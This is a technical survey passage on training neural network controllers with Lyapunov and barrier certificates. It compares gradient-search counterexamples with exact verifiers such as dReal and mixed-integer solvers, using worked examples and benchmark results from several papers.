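# Training neural controllers on counterexamples found by gradient search, and when their stability regions can be trusted

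## Stability certificates and the two ways of checking them

A controller is a rule that sets the input to a physical system based on the system's state. The input might be the torque on a pendulum or the thrust of a drone's rotors. Engineers traditionally wrote these rules as explicit formulas. Researchers now often train neural networks instead, because a network can represent control laws that would be very hard to write down. But nobody can tell from a network's weights whether the system it controls will come to rest at its target.

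One remedy is to train a second function alongside the controller, as a certificate of stability. The usual choice is a Lyapunov function, from the theory Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. If the function satisfies a few inequalities at every state in a suitable region, every motion that starts there ends at the target. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) credits Chang, Roohi and Gao with being the first to train a controller and a Lyapunov function jointly, in 2019. The inequalities are easy to test at any one state but hard to prove at every state, and training methods differ mainly in when they attempt the proof and with what tool.

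### The closed loop and its region of attraction

The state of a system is the list of numbers that fixes its future behaviour. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. In discrete time, a model f gives the next state from the present state and the input. Once a controller π chooses the input from the state, the input drops out of the description:

next x = f(x, π(x)) = g(x)

This is the closed-loop system, in which the next state depends only on the current one. In continuous time, the same substitution gives the differential equation ẋ = f(x, π(x)), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes.

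An equilibrium is a state where the closed-loop system stays if it starts there. The designer makes the target an equilibrium and shifts the coordinates to put it at zero. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. It is rarely the whole state space. For example, a pendulum with a weak motor may fall before the controller can catch it if it has tipped too far. For a nonlinear system under a neural controller, this set normally has no formula, and a simulation tests only one starting state at a time. A Lyapunov function gives a smaller region that provably lies inside the region of attraction.

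### The Lyapunov conditions

In discrete time a Lyapunov function V has to meet three conditions on the region it certifies:

1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 at every other state.
3. V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) at every state, for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

The third is the decrease condition. Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, because a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. Many methods build the first two conditions into the formula for V. For example, *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shifts a network's output so that it is zero at the equilibrium, takes its absolute value, and adds a term that grows with distance from the equilibrium. The decrease condition and the region where it has to hold must still be checked.

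The choice of region needs some care. The decrease condition guarantees nothing about a trajectory that wanders out of the states where it holds, so the region must be forward invariant, which means that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves. Sublevel sets of V, the states at which V is below a threshold ρ, almost have this property for free. If V is below ρ now and falls, it is still below ρ at the next step. The complication is that training and checking take place inside a box B, a rectangular range of states, and in discrete time a state can jump over the edge of the box in a single step. Yang and colleagues therefore take as their region S the states in B with V(x) < ρ, and require the following at every x in B:

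either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B

Every trajectory that starts in S converges to 0. The successor of any state in S lies in B and has V below ρ, so it is also in S, and so is every later state. The decrease condition therefore applies at every step, and after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, that is about half a per cent of the starting value after 50 steps. A small V also implies a small x. V is continuous and positive everywhere in the box except at 0, so for any small ball around 0, V has a positive minimum over the rest of the box. Once V drops below that minimum, the state must be inside the ball. This holds however small the ball is, so the state converges to 0.

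The factor κ sets a minimum speed, but convergence does not strictly need it. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves that the equilibrium attracts all nearby states if V(g(x)) < V(x) everywhere else. Suppose V levelled off at a value c above 0. The trajectory would then stay in a closed ring of states around the equilibrium, where the drop in V has a smallest value γ above 0. Once V came within γ of c, the next step would carry it below c, which is a contradiction. The paper also proves a converse, that if the dynamics are smooth and nearby states approach the equilibrium exponentially fast, then a Lyapunov function exists around it. This function can be built by adding up the squared distance from the equilibrium over enough future steps. A controller that meets these conditions therefore has a certificate, at least near the target, but training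 may not find it.

In continuous time the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x). The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory, so the condition makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−κt). A continuous trajectory can leave the box only by crossing its edge, so *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the motion not point outwards wherever the edge meets the region.

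### A one-dimensional example

The definitions are easiest to see on a system small enough to solve by hand. Take

next x = 0.5x + 0.5x³

with V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1. The formula describes the closed loop, so it already includes the controller.

Each step multiplies x by (1 + x²)/2. When |x| is below 1, this multiplier is below 1 and gets smaller as |x| does, so the state converges to 0. From 0.9, the state goes to about 0.81, then 0.68, 0.49 and 0.31. At 1 and −1 the multiplier is 1, so the state never moves. Further out the state grows, going from 1.1 to about 1.22, 1.51 and 2.46. The true region of attraction is therefore |x| < 1.

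The decrease condition asks for more. Since V(next x) = x²(1 + x²)²/4, the requirement that V(next x) be at most 0.9V(x) comes down, for any x other than 0, to

(1 + x²)²/4 ≤ 0.9, or x² ≤ 2√0.9 − 1 ≈ 0.897

The condition holds for |x| up to about 0.947 and fails at every larger |x|. Because V = x², the largest threshold ρ that can be certified with this V and κ is also about 0.897. Every state in that region moves towards 0, so none leaves the box.

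States between 0.947 and 1 converge even though the certificate cannot cover them. At x = 0.96, V falls from 0.922 to 0.851, a drop of 7.7 per cent, but κ requires 10 per cent. Lowering κ to 0.01 raises the limit on x² to about 0.990, which covers most of this strip. A counterexample is a state in a proposed region at which one of the conditions fails. It refutes the certificate, but the system may still be stable, as the strip shows. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional case in which trajectories converge to the origin even though an early candidate for V, a network of eight neurons, breaks the conditions in ten of the sixteen pieces into which it divides the box.

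### The counterexample-guided loop

When V and the controller are both neural networks, nobody can solve for ρ with a pencil, and V itself is unknown at the start. The standard procedure is counterexample-guided training, usually abbreviated CEGIS, for counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces it to work by Solar-Lezama and colleagues in 2006 on the automatic construction of computer programs. The idea is to guess a solution, check it, and let each failed check improve the next guess. For a controller and its Lyapunov function the loop runs as follows:

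1. Train both networks on a finite set of states, adjusting the weights to reduce the average violation of the conditions at those states.
2. Look for counterexamples in the candidate region, the region that the current V and ρ propose.
3. Add any counterexamples to the training set and return to step 1.
4. When step 2 turns up nothing, stop and put the candidate region forward.

The first step alone is ordinary machine learning, so, as Dawson and colleagues point out, zero violation on the training states is only statistical evidence that the conditions hold elsewhere. The second and third steps help by adding training states where the current networks violate the conditions.

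Step 2 can use either gradient search or a sound verifier. Gradient search, or projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a batch of random states and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that increases the violation, returning any state that leaves the box to its edge. This takes little computation because it needs only gradients, and a graphics processor can handle a large batch of states at once. A sound verifier is a program that reports a property as proved only if it holds at every state in the set. Some verifiers pass the conditions to a general-purpose solver for logical or integer constraints. Others, including α,β-CROWN, compute certified bounds, which are numbers that the violation provably cannot exceed anywhere in a block of states. When a bound is too loose to decide, they split the block into smaller ones, a procedure called branch and bound.

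The meaning of step 4 depends entirely on which tool searches for counterexamples. *PolarNet* (2026) gives a common short description of the scheme, in which a controller "is considered stable" once no counterexample can be found. That inference is sound if the search is guaranteed to find any counterexample that exists, but it is a guess if the search merely ran for a while without finding one.

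### Search and proof

The Lyapunov conditions must hold at every state in a region, so a single state that violates them is enough to rule the region out. Suppose someone proposes ρ = 0.95 for the one-dimensional system. The state x = 0.96 lies inside the proposed region, but V falls too slowly there. Anyone can confirm this by evaluating V twice, regardless of how the state was found.

Failing to find a violation does not prove that there are none. Suppose the proposal is ρ = 0.9, which is only slightly too large. The violating states then lie in two narrow intervals where |x| is between about 0.9473 and 0.9487, and they make up 0.15 per cent of the candidate region. A thousand states drawn at random from the region miss both intervals with a probability of about 23 per cent. More draws lower this probability but never to zero, and calculating it requires knowing how wide the intervals are.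 Gradient search usually finds violations far more efficiently than random draws do, though it can stall before reaching them. Either method can rule out violations only at the finitely many states it checks, and the region contains infinitely many.

A proof must also cover the states in between. Dawson and colleagues describe a simple method that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the violation can change from one state to its neighbours. If the conditions hold at every point of a grid by a large enough margin, they must also hold between the points. But the number of points grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 200 points along each axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs 40,000, and a planar quadrotor with six needs 64 trillion. The margin also vanishes at the equilibrium, where V and its decrease are both zero, so numerical verifiers commonly relax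 the conditions nearby. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out the states within a millionth of the origin, and *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) uses a weaker notion of stability, under which the system reaches a small box around the equilibrium in finite time.

A sound verifier can also fail to reach an answer. The verifier Li and colleagues describe either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or reaches its time limit and returns an inconclusive verdict. An exact check is one that keeps refining until it reaches one of these results. Running out of time is not evidence against the region, since the bounds may have been too loose. Similarly, a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the region is valid.

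Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking the conditions is co-NP-complete when V is piecewise linear, as it is for ReLU networks. This means that whenever the conditions fail, there is a short counterexample that a computer can check quickly, but in general there is no similarly short and checkable proof that they hold unless NP equals co-NP, which most theorists believe is false. Dawson and colleagues report that solver-based checks typically take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons in V, and they cite one method that its developers demonstrated only on networks of 16 neurons.

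Because exact verification takes so much computation, designers have made different choices about when to use it. Yarbrough and colleagues run an exact verifier in every round, as Chang, Roohi and Gao did in 2019, so training ends with a proof if the verifier finds no more counterexamples. Yang and colleagues train on gradient counterexamples alone and run the verifier only after training. In their experiments, the gradient counterexamples were good enough to guide the networks to a region that the verifier could then certify. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) also trains on gradient counterexamples, but lets training stop once the violation rate is below 1 per cent and the region has stopped growing, and it evaluates the result only empirically. All of these groups present a region of attraction, which leaves the question of where in the loop the exact check belongs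 and what a designer loses by running it late or not at all.

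## Neural Lyapunov Control and its successors: exact solvers inside the training loop

The first methods for training a controller together with a neural certificate ran the exact check in every round. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) paired a learner, which adjusts the controller and the certificate V by gradient descent, with a constraint solver that looks for states where the conditions fail. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) kept the loop but replaced the constraint solver with an optimiser that finds the worst violation in the box. Neither method is still state of the art, but they show most clearly what an exact solver contributes to training and why the computation it needs grows so fast. Much of the work since 2024 tries to avoid that computation.

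### A solver with a tolerance

Chang and colleagues work in continuous time and ask only that V̇, the rate of change of V along a trajectory, be negative, without the factor κ. V is a network with smooth tanh activations, because the solver needs a formula for its derivative. The controller is almost always a plain linear function of the state. Training starts it at the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard controller for a linear approximation of the system near its target. The learner then reduces what they call the Lyapunov risk over a sample of states:

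average of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))] + V(0)²

Next, the solver receives the opposite of what the designer hopes to prove. It looks for a state in the domain with

‖x‖² ≥ ε, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0

If there is no solution, V meets the conditions throughout the domain, except in a small ball around the equilibrium that the inequality with ε excludes.

The solver is dReal, and Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe how it works. dReal splits the domain into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to compute, for each box, a range that must contain every value of V and V̇ there. If the range rules out a violation, the box needs no more work. Otherwise dReal splits the box again. Where the conditions hold by a hair's breadth this splitting could go on for ever, so dReal stops at a tolerance δ and gives one of two answers:

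- **Unsatisfiable.** The formula has no solution.
- **δ-satisfiable.** A loosened formula, in which each inequality may miss by up to δ, has a solution, and dReal returns it.

According to the *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), this tolerance makes the question decidable. It also means that a state dReal returns may not be a true violation. In the earlier one-dimensional system, with V = x² and κ = 0.1, a proposed region with ρ = 0.89 is only just valid. At its edge, V(next x) − 0.9V(x) is about −0.006, and a counterexample needs a positive value. dReal may still return a state at the edge when δ = 0.01, even though V falls fast enough there, but not when δ = 0.001.

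The same thing happens close to the equilibrium at any tolerance, because the margin vanishes there. Even with δ = 0.001, every state within about 0.039 of zero satisfies the loosened formula. If the designer excludes the states within 0.04 of zero, dReal must return "unsatisfiable", which proves the rest of the region. This is why Chang and colleagues cut out a ball around the equilibrium and keep δ much smaller than ε.

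dReal's tolerance δ can produce spurious counterexamples, but when dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the original formula has no solution, whatever the value of δ. A spurious counterexample joins the training set like any other state. It can waste a round, because a state with no violation adds nothing to the Lyapunov risk and so gives the learner nothing to correct. Hu and colleagues train V to satisfy the conditions with a margin, and they warn that a margin below the solver's tolerance can create computational bottlenecks.

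Chang and colleagues tried the method on an inverted pendulum and a path-following vehicle (two state variables each), a two-link balancing robot (four), and the Caltech ducted fan, a model of a hovering aircraft (six). They report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of LQR. Total run time rose from 26 seconds for the pendulum to about 6,460 for the robot (the unit is evidently seconds). dReal accounted for 2 per cent of the pendulum's time and 7 per cent of the robot's, so gradient descent still took most of the time for systems of this size.

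The proofs are weaker than the word "exact" suggests. They say nothing about the ball around the equilibrium, so on their own they show that trajectories get close to the target but not that they converge to it. For the ducted fan and the balancing robot, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly once learning had converged, to keep dReal out of numerical trouble. These are the two systems with the most state variables. (The path-following code also contained an error, which a later section takes up.)

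### Networks as mixed-integer programs

Dai and colleagues wanted the controller to be a neural network as well, and wanted to find the worst violation rather than any violation. They worked in discrete time and turned the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi can find its global optimum.

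The encoding relies on networks whose neurons are piecewise linear. A ReLU neuron turns its input y into w = max(0, y). Dai and colleagues use the leaky variant, which has a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs, but the plain version in Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, is easier to read. Suppose y can range from a negative number y_lo to a positive number y_up. With a switch β that is either 0 or 1, the neuron becomes four inequalities:

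w ≥ 0

w ≥ y

w ≤ y_up · β

w ≤ y − y_lo · (1 − β)

If β = 1, the last line becomes w ≤ y, which together with w ≥ y gives w = y. The constraint w ≥ 0 then allows only inputs of 0 or more. If β = 0, the third line becomes w ≤ 0, so w = 0, and w ≥ y allows only inputs of 0 or less. The constraints therefore describe the neuron exactly. Chaining the layers encodes a whole network, with at most one switch per neuron. Schwan and colleagues add that tighter bounds y_lo and y_up can speed up the solver by letting it discard more combinations of switches early.

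They also prove that if two functions have an encoding of this kind, so does their composition. The decrease condition involves V(f(x, π(x))), so V, π and f must all be piecewise linear. Designers can make V and π piecewise linear, but f depends on the physical system, and a pendulum's equation of motion contains a sine, which is not piecewise linear. Dai and colleagues therefore train a third network on simulations of the system and prove stability for the network's approximation of it.

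The proof is therefore exact only for the learned dynamics network, and how much this matters depends on how closely the network fits the original equations. Its mean squared error was around 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and for a planar quadrotor, but around 10⁻⁴ for a three-dimensional quadrotor, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the three-dimensional quadrotor with its original equations, V sometimes increased during the flight, which the certificate is supposed to rule out. The quadrotor still reached its target in every simulation.

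For V they use

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(0) + |Rx|₁

where φ is the network, R is a trainable matrix of full column rank, and |·|₁ adds up absolute values. Without the last term, V would usually be linear near the equilibrium and so negative on one side of it. In each round the solver maximises V(next x) − (1 − κ)V(x) over the box B, and it does the same for violations of positivity. Both quantities are 0 at the equilibrium, so neither maximum can be below 0. A maximum of exactly 0 proves the condition throughout the box. A positive maximum comes with the state that attains it, and the solver also returns other counterexamples that it met on the way.

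In practice, Dai and colleagues stop training when the maximum is on the order of 10⁻⁶, because the solver has finite precision. This tolerance can let a tiny true violation through, so it errs in the opposite direction from dReal's. After training, they solve one more mixed-integer program to find the smallest value of V on the boundary of B, and use it as ρ. This leaves a small gap, because V could fall below ρ again outside B and one discrete step could land there. Yang and colleagues later closed this gap by requiring the next state to lie in B.

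### Two ways to train on the worst case

Dai and colleagues give two training procedures. One is the usual counterexample-guided loop, which adds the solver's counterexamples to a growing data set.

The other has no data set and lowers the maximum itself, as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights θ: the largest violation over x in B

This requires the gradient of a solver's answer with respect to the weights. After solving the mixed-integer program, the procedure freezes every switch at its optimal value and keeps only the constraints that hold with equality. What remains is a system of linear equations A s = b, where s collects the state and the values inside the networks. The largest violation is then

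γ = cᵀA⁻¹b + d

Here A, b, c and d are explicit functions of the weights, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of γ. Training moves the weights one small step against this gradient, then runs the solver again. The gradient exists only if a tiny change in the weights leaves the switch settings and the set of active constraints unchanged.

The table shows the sizes of the hidden layers and the average training times on relatively small boxes.

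| System | State variables | Dynamics network | Controller | V | Growing data set | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | none after 5 days | 65.7 h |

The data-set procedure is far faster than the min-max procedure on the pendulum but fails on the largest system, the three-dimensional quadrotor. Dai and colleagues suspect overfitting. They think a few counterexamples can represent a two-dimensional set of states but not a twelve-dimensional one, so training removes the violations in the data set and creates new ones elsewhere. On the planar quadrotor, the loss of the data-set procedure fluctuated wildly, while the min-max loss fell steadily. They rightly call the comparison inconclusive. The three-dimensional quadrotor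 had only three runs, and the average for the planar quadrotor leaves out two data-set runs that timed out after six hours.

Larger boxes took longer. The pendulum took up to three hours for a box covering a full turn of angles, and the planar quadrotor took a day. In 10,000 simulations of the planar quadrotor with its original equations, the neural controller reached the target 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for LQR.

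In each round, the solver finds the worst violation in the whole box, which a gradient search may miss. If it finds no violation, that round also serves as the final proof. But the loop may never reach that point, and Schwan and colleagues list this lack of a convergence guarantee among the drawbacks of such loops.

The switches make the solver slow. The decrease condition contains V twice, at the present state and at the next, so the hidden layers in the table amount to as many as 46 switches for the pendulum and 116 for the three-dimensional quadrotor. In the worst case, solving time doubles with each switch. Gurobi's method, branch and cut, usually avoids most of the combinations, but Dai and colleagues still identify the solver as the bottleneck. Systems with more state variables also need larger networks to represent the dynamics, the controller and V, so a higher dimension increases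 solving time both directly and through network size.

### Exact verifiers in the loop since 2024

Recent work keeps the verifier in the loop by reducing its workload, for example by breaking up the task. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) trains a controller to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions, with four state variables for position and velocity. Its certificate V starts at or below a threshold β, falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the craft reaches the docking area, and exceeds β at every unsafe state. V cannot fall for ever, so the craft must dock, and V stays at or below β on the way, so the craft never enters an unsafe state. The standard equations for relative motion in orbit are linear, so this encoding needs no learned model of the dynamics.

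In each round, Mandal and colleagues train the controller (two hidden layers of 20 neurons) and V (two hidden layers of 30) until the loss is zero, then call Marabou, an exact verifier for piecewise-linear networks. They add each counterexample and a sample of nearby states to the training data. With a 12-hour limit and five attempts per task, the basic version succeeded only once, for starting positions within 1 metre of the target along each axis. Fixing V's values by hand in the docking area and the unsafe region extended this to 3 metres.

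Training several controllers in sequence helped most. The first learns to dock from nearby, and each later one starts farther out and learns only to reach the region where its predecessor's certificate holds. Five controllers covered starting positions out to 11 metres, about 13 times the area, in a little over 5.7 hours, with a proof for the whole chain.

The strongest current case for exact verification in the training loop concerns barrier functions. A barrier function b defines a region b(x) ≥ 0 that contains no unsafe states and that the system can always be kept inside. It proves safety but not convergence, so it is a weaker certificate than a Lyapunov function. It is also much easier to check, because only states on the boundary b(x) = 0 matter, and at each of them some permitted input must keep the system from leaving the region.

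*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this for ReLU networks. Such a network divides the state space into pieces on which b is linear, and the verifier checks only the pieces that the boundary crosses. It finds one of them on a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then moves to neighbouring pieces by switching one neuron at a time and solving a small linear program to see whether the boundary continues there. On each piece it tries a quick sufficient test and solves the full nonlinear problem only if that test fails. During training, an extra loss term favours networks whose neurons switch in similar patterns along the boundary. On a spacecraft problem with six state variables, this term cut the number of boundary pieces from more than 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the region.

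The speed gains are large. On a system with eight state variables, Zhang and colleagues' verifier took 22.4 seconds to check a network with four layers of 16 neurons, while dReal and an earlier exact method for ReLU barrier functions both ran for more than three hours. On the spacecraft, it took 60 seconds, compared with about 299 for the earlier exact method. But the six- and eight-dimensional systems both have linear dynamics, which makes each piece far easier to check. The nonlinear examples have only two or three state variables.

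Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the verifier's counterexamples improve training. They trained eight combinations of system and network size, three times each, for at most 50 epochs. With the counterexamples, 12 of the 24 runs ended in a certificate, compared with one run without them. This is good evidence for training on counterexamples, but it does not show whether exact counterexamples work better than those from a gradient search, because the experiment only compared exact counterexamples with none.

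Checkers of this kind are still improving. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a certificate to be valid, with an algorithm that can prove or refute the certificate. A training loop needs both capabilities. Abate remarks that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works surprisingly well across many kinds of certificate, including Lyapunov functions.

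Hu and colleagues save time in another way, by calling dReal less often. They assume that the equations of motion are a weighted sum of known terms and estimate the weights from measurements. The estimate is exact if the data are noise-free and varied enough. When the data are noisy, they require V to fall for every model consistent with the measurements. They obtained dReal certificates for two systems with three state variables, the chaotic Lorenz system and a magnetically levitated ball, and, using noisy data, for a pendulum with two state variables. The networks had a single hidden layer of 50 or 80 neurons.

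They also deal with the ball around the equilibrium that Chang and colleagues left open. Inside it, they replace the neural V with a quadratic function based on the linearised system, which works if the ball is small enough relative to the curvature of the dynamics. But they estimate the curvature as the largest value over a dense sample of states, which is not a proven bound. For the Lorenz system, the ball could be eight times as wide and still meet the condition, so a moderate underestimate of the curvature would not affect the result. For the levitated ball system, the margin is a factor of about 1.5, so the proof near the equilibrium depends on the sample not underestimating the curvature by much.

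dReal runs during training here, not only afterwards, but it does not run in every round. An inner loop looks for counterexamples with gradient search and retrains until the search finds none. For the levitated ball, Hu and colleagues added a particle swarm, a search that needs no gradients and so still works where the tanh neurons flatten out. Only when these searches come back empty does dReal check the candidate. If it finds a violation, states from around that violation join the training set and the inner loop starts again. Hu and colleagues report the final certificates but not how many candidates dReal rejected along the way, so their examples leave open whether its counterexamples shaped the networks or whether it only confirmed what the cheaper searches had already achieved.

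## Neural Lyapunov control for discrete-time systems (2023): gradient search first, exact solver second

Hu and colleagues run fast searches in an inner loop and an exact solver outside it, an arrangement that goes back at least to 2023. That year Junlin Wu, Andrew Clark, Yiannis Kantaros and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, put what they call gradient-based approximate verification inside the training loop and kept a mixed-integer solver for the proof. Later methods certify much larger regions on the same benchmarks, but the paper's ablation experiments, which swap out one component at a time, still show how much time gradient search saves and what it cannot replace.

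### Stability up to a small box

Wu and colleagues ask V to fall by a fixed amount ζ at each step, where the earlier definition used a fixed fraction κ. Their box B contains every state whose coordinates all lie between −γ and γ. Inside it they cut out a much smaller box of half-width ε around the equilibrium. The conditions, which they call ε-stability, are V(0) = 0 and, at every state of B outside the small box,

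V(x) > 0 and V(next x) < V(x) − ζ, for some fixed ζ above 0

Requiring V to fall by a fixed amount ζ at each step means excluding some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. V is continuous and equals 0 at the equilibrium, so close to it V is already smaller than ζ and cannot fall by ζ without becoming negative. Verification near the origin can also fail for practical reasons, which the conference slides for *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* give as numerical instability and limited precision.

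Chang and colleagues had also cut out a neighbourhood, but Wu and colleagues work out what the remaining conditions guarantee. As long as the state stays outside the small box, V falls by more than ζ at every step. V cannot be negative there, so the state must enter the box within V(x₀)/ζ steps, where x₀ is the starting state. In the one-dimensional example, with V = x² and ε = 0.1, V falls by more than 0.007 wherever |x| is between 0.1 and 0.99. From x = 0.9, where V is 0.81, the state must therefore reach the box within 116 steps, and it actually takes six.

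The state may leave the small box again, since the conditions don't restrict the step after it enters. Wu and colleagues bound the size of that step using Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the controller and V. They show that V then stays at or below c₂ε, where c₂ depends on those constants, and that the state keeps returning to the small box. The proof requires c₂ε to be smaller than the threshold ρ and the controller's output at the equilibrium to be close to the input that holds the system there. If the conditions hold for a small enough ε, the state ends up as close to the equilibrium as the designer likes and stays that close. But the designer fixes ε before the check, at 0.1 in all four benchmarks, so each certificate proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

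### The training loop

Wu and colleagues take the first controller either from LQR or from reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, here with a higher reward the closer the state is to the target. They then hold the controller fixed and pre-train V with gradient search alone. Before the main loop begins, they fill a buffer with random states from the box and create an empty permanent set. The loop runs as follows:

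1. Draw a random sample of fixed size from the buffer.
2. Draw fresh random states from the box and run gradient search from each of them.
3. Keep the resulting states at which V is 0 or less, or at which V falls by no more than a small margin. Discard the rest.
4. Update both networks with one gradient step on the buffer sample, the states from step 3 and the whole permanent set. Then add the states from step 3 to the buffer.
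5. After a fixed number of passes through steps 1 to 4, run the exact solver. If it proves the conditions, stop. Otherwise add its counterexamples to the permanent set and go back to step 1.

The search in step 2 has two objectives. One is V(x) itself, which the search tries to push down to 0 or below. The other is V(x) − V(next x), the amount by which V falls in one step. Writing F for either objective, each move of the search is

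x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇F(x)))

Every coordinate moves the same distance α, in the direction that lowers F, and the clip keeps the state in the box. (The printed paper has a plus sign in this formula, which would lead away from violations. The slides have the minus.)

Counterexamples from gradient search go into the buffer, where a later update may or may not draw them again, while those from the solver stay in the permanent set and are used in every later update. Wu and colleagues do this because training on every counterexample ever found would get slower and slower, and training on counterexamples alone could distort the networks in parts of the box that the sample barely covers. Training still needs to include the difficult states, and a state that only the solver found is likely to be one of them.

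The main term of the loss is max(0, V(next x) − V(x) + η), where a larger η requires a larger drop in V. There are two options for positivity. The first removes all the constant terms from V's network, which makes V(0) = 0, and then penalises a negative certified lower bound on V over the box. The second subtracts V(0) from the network's output and penalises states where the result is too low. The certified bound in the first option comes from α,β-CROWN, so a sound verifier already influences the weights directly. However, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this covers only positivity and not the decrease condition, which is harder.

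Training succeeds only when the solver proves the conditions. If time runs out first, it fails, however long gradient search has gone without finding a violation. Wu and colleagues describe the solver as a last resort, but their algorithm calls it on a fixed schedule, whether or not the search is still finding counterexamples. Hu and colleagues' later rule uses the solver more sparingly, calling it only when the search finds no counterexamples.

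### Keeping the original equations

Wu and colleagues encode the ReLU networks with switches, as Dai and colleagues did. They divide the box into cells and enclose the original equations in each cell between linear lower and upper bounds, rather than replacing the dynamics with a third network. The solver may then choose any next state between the bounds.

This allows behavior that the real system can't produce, so if the solver still finds no violation, the real system has none. If it does find one, Wu and colleagues evaluate the original equations at that state. If the violation is real, they use the state as a counterexample. Otherwise the bounds were too loose, and they split that cell into smaller ones.

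The simplest bounds use a Lipschitz constant, and the gap between them grows steadily from one corner of the cell. Where the dynamics are convex, a chord above the curve and a tangent below it give tighter bounds. For the one-dimensional system on the cell from 0.8 to 0.9, the Lipschitz bounds are about 0.34 apart at the far end, while the chord and a tangent at the midpoint are only about 0.003 apart. Wu and colleagues mostly choose cells where the tighter bounds apply.

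The encoding also needs limits on the input of every neuron. V has no natural scale, since multiplying a valid V by any positive constant gives another valid V. An arbitrary limit, however large, could therefore exclude values that the network takes and hide a violation. Wu and colleagues calculate the limits with interval arithmetic. To save time when cells have to run one after another, they check every cell on the first call and then only the cells that failed. Once these all pass, they check the whole box again, because retraining may have introduced a violation in a cell that passed before.

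### From the box to a sublevel set

Dai and colleagues set ρ to the smallest value of V on the edge of the box. This is enough to keep trajectories inside the box in continuous time, but not in discrete time, where one step can jump over the edge.

Wu and colleagues therefore first compute a bound M on the size of every coordinate of the next state, from any starting state in the box. They then use the solver to find the minimum of V over the shell between the box and the larger box of half-width M, and set ρ slightly below it. A state in the box with V at or below ρ cannot leave the box in one step, because it would land in the shell, where V is above ρ, and V decreases on each step. States in the small box around the equilibrium need a separate argument, again from the Lipschitz constants.

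The 2023 paper explains why taking the minimum over the edge alone is not enough. Yang and colleagues later describe earlier methods, including this one, as doing that, but their description does not fit the paper.

The thickness of the shell depends on how far the state can move in one step. For path tracking, Wu and colleagues' formula gives M = 3.1 for a box of half-width 3, so the shell is thin. For the pendulum, whose motor can change the angular velocity by several units in one step, the formula gives about 22.6 for a box of half-width 12. V must then stay above ρ far outside the region where training enforces any conditions.

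### Four benchmarks

The benchmarks are an inverted pendulum, a vehicle following a circular path, a cartpole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) and PVTOL (a planar aircraft with vertical take-off). Wu and colleagues ran their method with ten random seeds and report a 100 per cent success rate on every system. The table gives average run times and the sizes of the stability regions, measured as areas or volumes in the units of the state variables.

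| System | State variables | Half-width of box | Time | Average region | Largest region | Best baseline average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 12 | 8.1 s | 61 | 123 | 14 (LQR) |
| Path tracking, from LQR | 2 | 3 | 9.8 s | 8 | 12.5 | 1.8 (sum of squares) |
| Path tracking, from reinforcement learning | 2 | 3 | 14 s | 9 | 16 | 1.8 (sum of squares) |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 | 0.9 h | 0.021 | 0.045 | none |
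| PVTOL | 6 | 1 | 13 h | 0.011 | 0.028 | none |

For the PVTOL row, an error in the code left part of the box unchecked, as a later section explains. The 14 seconds for path tracking exclude about 155 seconds of reinforcement learning, so starting from LQR takes much less time overall and gives nearly the same region.

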